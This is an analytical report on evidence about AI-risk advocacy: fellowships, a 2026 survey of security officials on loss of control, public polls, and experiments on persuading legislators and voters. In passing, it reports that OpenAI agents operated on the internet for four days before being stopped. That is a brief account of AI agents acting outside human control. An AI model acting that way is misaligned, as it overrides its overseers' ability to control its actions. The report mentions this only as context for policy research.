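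Offices that host AI fellows may also have been more interested in AI to begin with. Horizon's matching process offers a way around this problem, because most fellows receive several offers and so some offices that want a fellow don't get one. A researcher could compare the bills introduced over the next two years by offices that got a fellow and offices that wanted one but didn't. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second introduced a bill on catastrophic risk, the fellows might account for the 10-point difference. But with only fifteen congressional placements, 10 points would amount to one or two offices, which could easily be chance. Fellows may also prefer the offices that are already the most active.

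### A larger programme with different critics

Horizon has expanded since the Examiner's article. Its 2027 class will be the first with senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years of experience and will earn $190,000 or more. Horizon expects them to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. It has also started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people with government or policy experience to executive branch offices as quickly as possible. Its new AI Policy Leadership Network offers senior officials dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

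In 2023, criticism of Horizon came mostly from researchers and civil rights advocates who thought its backers would help the AI industry avoid rules on present harms. By 2025, a conservative newspaper was complaining about fellows' work on export controls, which Nvidia strongly opposed. Horizon gave much the same reply both times, saying that it takes no policy positions and that the hosts decide what the fellows do.

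The move towards the executive branch may make future claims easier to check, because federal agencies, unlike members of Congress, are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. A journalist can request the memos that a fellow wrote at an agency.

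## Surveys of officials and voters

Few former officials have signed letters on AI risk, and colleagues who stay silent may disagree with them. Advocates also say that the public supports them. Surveys can test whether other officials and the public agree with the advocates, but many of the best-known ones use volunteer samples, and campaigners paid for some.

### The officials' survey of September 2026

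On 2 September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank that had proposed an early-warning system for loss of control, published a survey of 111 national security specialists. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, partnered with IST on the survey and supported it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) take sole responsibility for the analysis in *AI and the Future of National Security*. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in probability forecasts.

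About 97 of the respondents (87%) worked or had worked for the US government, typically for ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired lieutenant generals. DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* that nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department, but the underlying figure, 47%, covers only those with government experience. That is about 45 people, or 41% of the whole sample.

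| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 40% of respondents said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most said below 1% |
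| Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in return for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to answer |

The exact wording of the first question is unclear because the report's appendices do not include the questionnaire. The report describes AI operating "outside human control", while the press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it". OpenAI's agents, which operated on the internet for four days in July before anyone stopped them, arguably fit the first description but not the second.

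IST also overstated the result. The press release said that 33% of respondents "expected" a loss of control, but 33% was the median probability, and someone who gives an event a one-in-three chance expects it not to happen. Lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years (the event is summarised in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Only some respondents were that confident, since the answers clustered at both extremes.

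Although 87% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of people losing control of AI, only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills millions. Many must therefore think that people could lose control without such a catastrophe. Some may have been thinking of a slow process, since 39% ranked humans gradually ceding decisions to AI among their top three threats. Advocates can cite the survey as evidence that these officials take loss of control seriously, but not that they expect extinction.

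IST opened its press release with the claim that a majority of experts put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both of the questions behind that claim, and the majority was 61% of them, or about 34 people. That is 31% of the full sample. The 61% includes people whose two answers fell in the same range. Only 45% of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than the highest they would tolerate.

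The respondents partly agreed with advocates on policy. Their most common worry was deliberate misuse by adversaries, which 72% put in their top three threats. On the pace of development, 38% chose a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is the finding that comes closest to supporting FLI's position on superintelligence.

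Respondents considered model testing the most effective protection against catastrophe and international coordination the least effective. This is encouraging for Mark Beall, who asked Congress for a testing programme, but less so for those hoping to slow AI by international agreement. A minority rejected the whole framework. One respondent wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy" (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

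### Why 111 volunteers cannot represent all officials

IST invited people it could reach, mostly through professional networks (convenience sampling), then asked respondents to suggest others (snowball sampling). Both methods favour people who know each other and share interests. In this sample, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Officials who regard AI as ordinary software were less likely to be invited, and less likely to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions for $150.

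IST sent 350 invitations, so about two-thirds of the people it invited did not complete the survey. If all 111 respondents answered the question on loss of control, about 97 of them gave a probability of at least 10%. Had none of the 239 others agreed, the share among everyone invited would be

97 ÷ 350 ≈ 28%,

and had all of them agreed, it would be

(97 + 239) ÷ 350 = 96%.

The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer. The range also doesn't cover the many thousands of officials whom IST never invited.

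Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important issue. They also note that everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top, and that 16 people answered in an interview, where they may have wanted to sound responsible. The data checks showed that 19 people gave dates in an impossible order when asked for an early, a middle and a late date for the arrival of human-level AI or superintelligence. Most of these were probably slips, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences, such as between 30% and 35%.

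A random sample would be hard to obtain, because there is no public list of people who have held senior security posts. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said that her organisation found this group very difficult to reach. Only about 14 of the survey's respondents had never served in government, so if 97 people gave a probability of at least 10%, at least 83 of them were current or former officials. That is far more officials than signed any of the letters on AI risk.

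Respondents answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Tkeshelashvili was sure that the breach and similar incidents would have influenced the results. Forecasts about AI can go out of date within days. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Shortly after that survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, a step close to such a restriction.

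### Staff in Congress and the agencies

No public survey appears to measure how likely members of Congress or their staff think a loss of control is. Existing surveys of congressional staff cover other topics, and IST's sample includes only about 16 people who had worked in Congress.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, apparently from early 2024, asked which bills Congress was likely to pass that year. Only 13% of respondents expected AI regulation to pass (16% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans), the same share as for a bill on banking for the marijuana industry. AI regulation did not pass that year. The question measures confidence in Congress, so the responses don't show how worried aides were about AI.

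Congressional aides seem closer to the advocates than to the White House on preemption. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid for AI* (2026) reports that 57% of House and Senate aides backed a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules over a single federal mandate. The word "reasonable" probably raised that figure, because it implies that the other answer is unreasonable.

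Surveys can reach far more officials than IST's did. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, almost nineteen times as many people as IST reached. It found that 27% use AI to inform their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. Including one or two of IST's questions in a survey of that size would give a much better idea of whether concern about loss of control extends beyond AI specialists.

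Other surveys of specialists support two of IST's findings. In April 2026, the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton surveyed 105 federal IT and cybersecurity managers. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports that 79% were very or extremely worried that adversaries would use AI to speed up cyberattacks, which matches the IST respondents' concern about misuse. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in this result. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* that the experts disagreed about almost everything except that nobody is prepared to govern the AI that may be coming. IST's respondents had similarly little confidence in institutions.

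### What the public says

FLI released a national poll with its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Hardin reports in the press release that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, used the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% includes people who were undecided or wanted only modest changes, and only 64% supported holding back superintelligence.

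The press release describes the status quo as "unregulated development", and few people will say they favour anything unregulated. It gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions.

Independent polls also find that the public is worried, with only small differences between the parties. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The same year, Gallup found that 80% of adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's think tank, which is better known for urging the country to stay ahead of China, so the result is harder to dismiss as a campaigner's poll.

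Neither poll measures fear of catastrophe. A person can be concerned about AI because of jobs, fraud or electricity bills, and the mention of "data security" may have persuaded Gallup respondents who never think about superintelligence.

The quality of a public poll depends more on how the pollster finds people than on how many answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a probability-based panel, in which the researchers choose people at random and invite them to join. Its survey of February and March 2026 had 1,330 respondents. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the population, which costs some precision. They put that cost at a "design effect" of 1.68, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,330 ÷ 1.68 ≈ 792 people. The margin of error is therefore about

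0.98 ÷ √792 ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

The Annenberg researchers repeated the main questions in June and July and broke the answers down by party, so their surveys can show whether the parties' views are diverging.

The AI Policy Institute, a group that wants stricter rules, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February 2026. The institute's *New Polling* gives a margin of error of 2.1 points, which is smaller than Annenberg's. However, a margin of error covers only random sampling error, and the institute used web panels, whose members typically sign up themselves. Weighting by age, education and past vote can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how comfortable panel members are with technology.

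### Two questions about a pause

Two polls on FLI's 2023 pause letter show how much wording can affect support. The polling company YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they supported a pause. Between 58% and 61% did, depending on the version of the poll. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about the same pause in more neutral terms and found 51% in favour and 25% opposed.

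A majority supported the pause with either wording, but the difference in wording may have raised support by seven to ten points, enough to turn a narrow majority into a comfortable one. Differences between the two samples could also explain some of the gap.

Common Dreams reports that in more recent polling, more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development, the idea behind the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. Support may have grown since 2023, but the two results are comparable only if the questions were the same. Voters who support a pause also don't necessarily support the bill's severe penalties.

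### Agreement and importance

Respondents can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, so members of Congress care more about whether voters will reward or punish them for what they do about AI. Political scientists call this salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others. Pollsters can measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list, or by asking whether they would vote against a candidate over the issue.

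Suppose that 70% of a district's voters support an AI safety bill and 20% oppose it, but that only 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote because of it. The bill's sponsor would gain

0.70 × 0.02 = 1.4% of the vote

and lose

0.20 × 0.10 = 2.0%.

The sponsor of a bill with a 50-point lead would then lose votes. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a member can read a favourable poll and still do nothing. The opposite could also happen if a small group of voters cares intensely about catastrophe and hardly anyone on the other side cares.

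Voters may also care about AI without caring about catastrophe. In April 2026 Sanders wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that AI threatened jobs, democracy "and maybe the human race". He cited a Quinnipiac University poll which found that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good and 70% expected it to reduce the number of jobs (quoted in Currier 2026). These are good reasons for Congress to pay attention to AI, but neither result is about human survival.

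### Polls as a lobbying tool

Advocates choose where to poll as well as what to ask. The AI Policy Institute, which is linked to Beall's AI Policy Network, also surveyed voters in ten competitive House districts, where members have more reason to worry about local opinion than those in safe seats. One was New York's 17th, whose Republican representative, Mike Lawler, co-sponsored the Stop Rogue AI Act that September. The July breach explains the bill's timing far better than the winter poll does.

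Pooled results are less useful to an individual member of Congress than they appear. If the institute's 3,969 respondents were spread evenly over the eight states, the margin of error for each state would be about 5.9 points (2.1 × √8). A senator from Maine or Alaska could reasonably ask for a larger sample from their own state.

Sponsors can also overstate a result when they summarise it. IST said in its press release that 93% of the survey's cybersecurity respondents favoured "mandatory regulations". The survey had 42 such respondents, and the 93% includes everyone who wanted some form of standard. Only 26% chose the option the report describes as mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The rest preferred sector-specific rules, either alone or combined with a federal minimum.

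FLI's own use of the survey was more restrained. According to Mauro, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads FLI's work on AI and national security, made three suggestions to policymakers at the launch. He wanted water systems, rural power companies and other poorly funded operators to get access to the best defensive tools, and he wanted detailed talks with China. He also wanted more use of the executive branch's existing powers, because "Congress is slow". He did not present the survey as support for a ban on superintelligence.

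The AI industry can use the same techniques. A pollster who asks whether companies should have to follow 50 different sets of rules will find support for preempting state laws, and one who first mentions China's progress will probably find more support for developing AI quickly. A legislator who receives two contradictory polls should ask both sponsors for the full questionnaire.

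## Experiments on what persuades legislators and voters

Experiments can show what changes officials' and voters' minds about AI, while surveys only record what they think. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives a message, so any later difference between the people who received it and those who didn't is due to either the message or chance. In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a senator's retirement divides people in a similarly arbitrary way. Only a few studies of either kind deal with AI, and most of those test voters rather than legislators.

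### Emails to state legislators

Daniel Schiff, who doubted that the Humans First letter would change anything by itself, had already tested how legislators respond to advocacy about AI. In late 2021, he and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They describe the experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023).

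Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some contained a story about AI, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others contained expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The Schiffs recorded who clicked on the links, and who registered for and attended a webinar that December.

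Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. (In a later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the Schiffs put the figure for stories at 30%.) These are relative increases. Suppose that 5% of offices responded to the control email. Expert information would then have raised the share to

5% × 1.28 = 6.4%,

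and a story would have raised it to 6.7%. With about 2,400 offices in each group, that is 34 extra offices for expert information and 41 for stories. The 5% is invented, but it shows why the Schiffs treat the two approaches as equally effective. A difference of seven offices could easily be luck.

Emails that focused on ethics did as well as those that focused on economics, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices responded more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, which suggests that advocates do best with legislators who are new to the subject. Offices also responded more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, so those that most needed help were often the least likely to respond.

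All of this is evidence only of attention. A click takes seconds and may come from an aide. An office that clicks might want to regulate AI or to protect a local company from regulation. Attending a webinar takes more effort but doesn't commit anyone to a position. The Schiffs' measures end with the webinar, so they don't show whether any office later held a hearing or changed a bill.

The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and the stories the Schiffs describe are about wrongful arrest and competition with China rather than extinction. Every email came from the same think tank, so the experiment did not test whether a retired general would have drawn more clicks than a professor.

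### From clicks to positions

*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can make state legislators less supportive of childcare policies. The effect may be weaker for AI, a less familiar subject, because legislators may resist a story more when they already have an opinion. Still, advocates can't assume that the story legislators click on most will also win the most votes.

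Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, measured legislators' positions directly. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of the bills, picked at random. That gave him about 300 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and about 900 without. Because the same legislators appear in both groups, differences in their politics or intelligence can't easily explain the result.

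The dissertation *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) argues that information of this kind affects the positions legislators take. A position on a bill is closer to policy than a click is, though the bill may still not become law. Zelizer's experiment is a better guide to the work of congressional fellows than to that of outside advocates, because he briefed legislators on behalf of their own caucus and they had less reason to suspect him of promoting an agenda.

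### The distraction claim

Since the 2023 extinction statement, critics have argued that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Some of Horizon's critics made this argument about lawmakers. The claim could mean that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias, or that institutions with limited time and money spend less of both on bias even if everyone still cares.

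In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments in which about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read different accounts of AI's risks. Warnings about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post. Participants remained more worried about present problems such as bias, misinformation and unemployment than about catastrophe.

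Emma Hoes announced the result by writing that people put these threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, another LessWrong post, objects to that phrase but points out that any bias it reveals would have worked against the finding, since a researcher who regards extinction as science fiction has little reason to defend the people who warn about it.

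The experiments are strong evidence that a warning about extinction does not make an ordinary reader indifferent to bias. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of such warnings, because participants in an online experiment read for only a few minutes. Hoes was cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

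The result leaves the question about institutions open, because Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how legislators spend their time. Committees have limited time for hearings, whereas a survey respondent can be very concerned about every subject at once. If a subcommittee has ten days for hearings on AI and gives four to loss of control, only six remain for discrimination, fraud and jobs, even if every member cares about those subjects as much as before. But alarm about extinction might persuade the chair to hold fifteen days of hearings. After four days on loss of control, the other subjects would then have eleven, one more than if they had received all of the original ten. To find out which effect occurs, a researcher would have to classify hearings, staff assignments and bills by subject over several years, and then estimate what Congress would have done without the warnings.

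### Concern and action among voters

Extinction seems to be a poor subject for mobilising the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk did worse than any other theme. According to *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post by a communications specialist, existential risk came last in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best.

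Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons why warnings of extinction may persuade less well. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and they underestimate exponential growth, so a warning that AI could soon improve very quickly sounds implausible. An extinction story also gives them nobody in particular to identify with or protect. These explanations are reasonable, but a message test can't establish why one message did worse than another.

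In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a larger randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the results as an index, on which environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores appear to be relative to the top harm, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of participants were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which makes the trial more convincing than one that only measures intentions.

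The Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Campaigners should be cautious about concluding that anger causes action, because the researchers assigned the harms at random but not the anger. People already inclined to protest may get angry more easily.

This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, since a reader can become more worried about extinction and still see nothing useful to do about it. Extinction may still be a suitable subject for a meeting with a legislator, who can introduce a bill. The same LessWrong post reports that ControlAI, a campaign with a team of three, used arguments about catastrophe to win public support from more than a hundred British parliamentarians, though nobody knows how many would have signed up after hearing a different argument.

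A much smaller study found large changes in opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who completed surveys before and after attending a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

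The difference between newcomers and experts resembles the Schiffs' finding that less experienced states responded more. But the Harvard study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Participants also answered minutes after hearing the case for concern, and may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The share who called the risk a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, or by about three people.

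### Testing the speaker

None of these experiments shows whether a warning works better when it comes from a particular person. Engagious, an opinion research firm, came closer to testing this in July and August 2026 with "dial tests", in which focus group members turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. It reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

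In July the script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants had not heard about, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants who had regarded catastrophe as far-fetched now had a real incident to think about, and many were horrified.

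The comparison is suggestive but not a fair test of executives against an incident. The August groups met on different dates and heard a script with other changes, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and its summary does not report the number of participants or name a sponsor. In July, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the argument about extinction may have been unnecessary.

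### Military endorsements

Research on military leaders gives a better idea of how a senior officer's name can affect public opinion. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) ran a series of survey experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews. They asked Americans about possible military interventions abroad and told some of them what senior military leaders thought.

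Participants became more opposed to an intervention when they learned that the leaders opposed it. Learning that the leaders supported it raised support by a smaller amount. Golby and colleagues describe this as an ability to "nudge" opinion under certain conditions. They also used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. The leaders' views worked mainly by changing whether people thought a mission was legitimate, and less by changing whether they expected it to succeed. This breakdown is less certain than the main result because the researchers assigned the endorsements at random but could not assign the beliefs.

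If the same pattern holds for AI, former officers would have more effect when they oppose something, such as chip sales to China, than when they endorse a new system of audits. They might also be better at making a worry respectable than at convincing anyone that a particular policy will work. The superintelligence statement that Mike Mullen signed would use both strengths, since it calls for a prohibition and includes little about enforcement.

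But the experiments concern military leaders as a group, on a question that Golby and colleagues place "squarely within the zone of military expertise", which does not include AI that escapes human control. Former officers would probably be more persuasive about the Chinese military's use of AI, the subject on which they have signed most readily, though no experiment has compared the two. The participants were also ordinary citizens, whom Golby and colleagues describe as too busy to follow foreign policy closely. Members of the House Armed Services Committee hear from officers every week and may be harder to impress or more trusting of them.

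In an earlier report, *Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2013), the same researchers warned that politicians who knew about the effect might seek officers' endorsements and so politicise the military. They recommended more public testimony to Congress, where officers can give qualified advice and members can question it. Advocates who collect retired officers' signatures face a milder version of this problem, because each campaign makes later signatures look more like ordinary politics.

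### When a lobbyist's senator leaves

Former officials also have contacts, and economists have estimated what those are worth. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2011), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had previously worked for a member of Congress. These lobbyists earn more than others, but this could be because they are more talented or know more about Congress. To separate contacts from talent, the researchers looked at what happened when a lobbyist's old employer left office, since the lobbyist then loses the contact but is as talented as before.

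They used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008, in periods of six months. In simplified form, their model is

log *R* = *α* + *βP* + other factors,

where *R* is the revenue from a lobbyist's contracts in one period, *α* is that lobbyist's usual level, and *P* is the number of former employers still in Congress. The quantity of interest is *β*, the value of one serving contact. The "other factors" include experience and the fortunes of lobbyists connected to the same party and chamber, so the model doesn't mistake a bad year for Republicans for the loss of one Republican senator.

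Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average when their former senator left. For a typical lobbyist with $760,000 a year in contracts, that is

0.24 × $760,000 ≈ $182,000.

The researchers count a contract's full value for every lobbyist who shares it, so the drop in revenue is not a pay cut of the same size. Revenue had not been falling before then, so a gradual decline in the lobbyist's work is unlikely to explain the drop. Three years after the senator left, revenue was still about 20% lower.

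The loss depended on the departing member's power. Lobbyists connected to a senator on the Senate Finance Committee lost 36% and those connected to one on Senate Appropriations lost 31%, while those whose senator sat on neither committee had no measurable loss. The effect for the House as a whole was small and could have been due to chance, but lobbyists connected to a member of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee lost 35%.

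The Senate result comes from 88 lobbyists, which is enough to detect a large average effect but leaves few lobbyists per committee. A more serious limit is that revenue measures only what clients will pay, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clients obtained better laws. Firms presumably wouldn't keep paying for nothing, but they could overestimate how much contact with a senator achieves.

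### Credibility and access

The military experiments are about credibility, while the lobbying study is about access. Credibility can persuade people who don't know the speaker, including readers, and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs keeps that title for life. Access depends on whether particular people remain in office and how much power they have.

Credibility with voters and access to legislators don't always go together. Mullen's name can reassure voters, but a former aide unknown to the public may find it easier to get a meeting with a committee chair. A group that wants signatures for a public letter should therefore look for different people from a group that wants to change a clause in a bill.

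Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think former members of Congress may benefit from contacts even more than former staff do, while former agency employees may rely more on expertise. If so, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart have an advantage in private meetings that Matt Pottinger, who served in the White House, may lack. Carson's contacts would lose value as the members he served with retire, unless he keeps making new ones. ARI doesn't have paying clients as a lobbying firm does, so the loss wouldn't show in its income.

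The change of Congress in January 2027 could provide a natural experiment. A researcher could compare former officials whose closest colleagues in Congress lost or retired with those whose colleagues stayed, and count how often each group testified or met members over the following year. The meeting counts would have to come from the advocates' own calendars, since lobbying reports leave such meetings out.

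### Former officials and members of Congress

No published experiment appears to test whether former officials persuade members of Congress about AI risk or any similar issue. Studies of legislators have not varied the messenger, which has been done only in studies of the public. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab also planned to vary the harm but not the speaker.

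The simplest test would send every congressional office the same invitation to a briefing on loss of control. A former official would sign a third of the invitations, a scientist another third and an AI company employee the rest, and the researcher would count acceptances. Congress has 535 members, so each group would have about 178 offices. If 10% accepted the scientist's invitation and 20% the former official's, the researcher would detect the difference only about three times in four. The researcher would usually miss a smaller effect, such as the 34% increase that the Schiffs found.

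The Schiffs chose state legislators partly to get a large enough sample. Repeating their experiment with different signatories would give about 2,400 offices in each group, enough to reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 12.5%. State legislators have less staff than members of Congress and deal with different agencies, but they write many of the AI laws that Congress later copies.

Advocates may not want to run the congressional version. They would have to send some of their best-connected people to randomly chosen offices instead of to members they know, and aides who compared invitations would soon notice the experiment. Random assignment would also mostly test credibility, because researchers can vary the name on an invitation but not a former official's existing relationship with the recipient.
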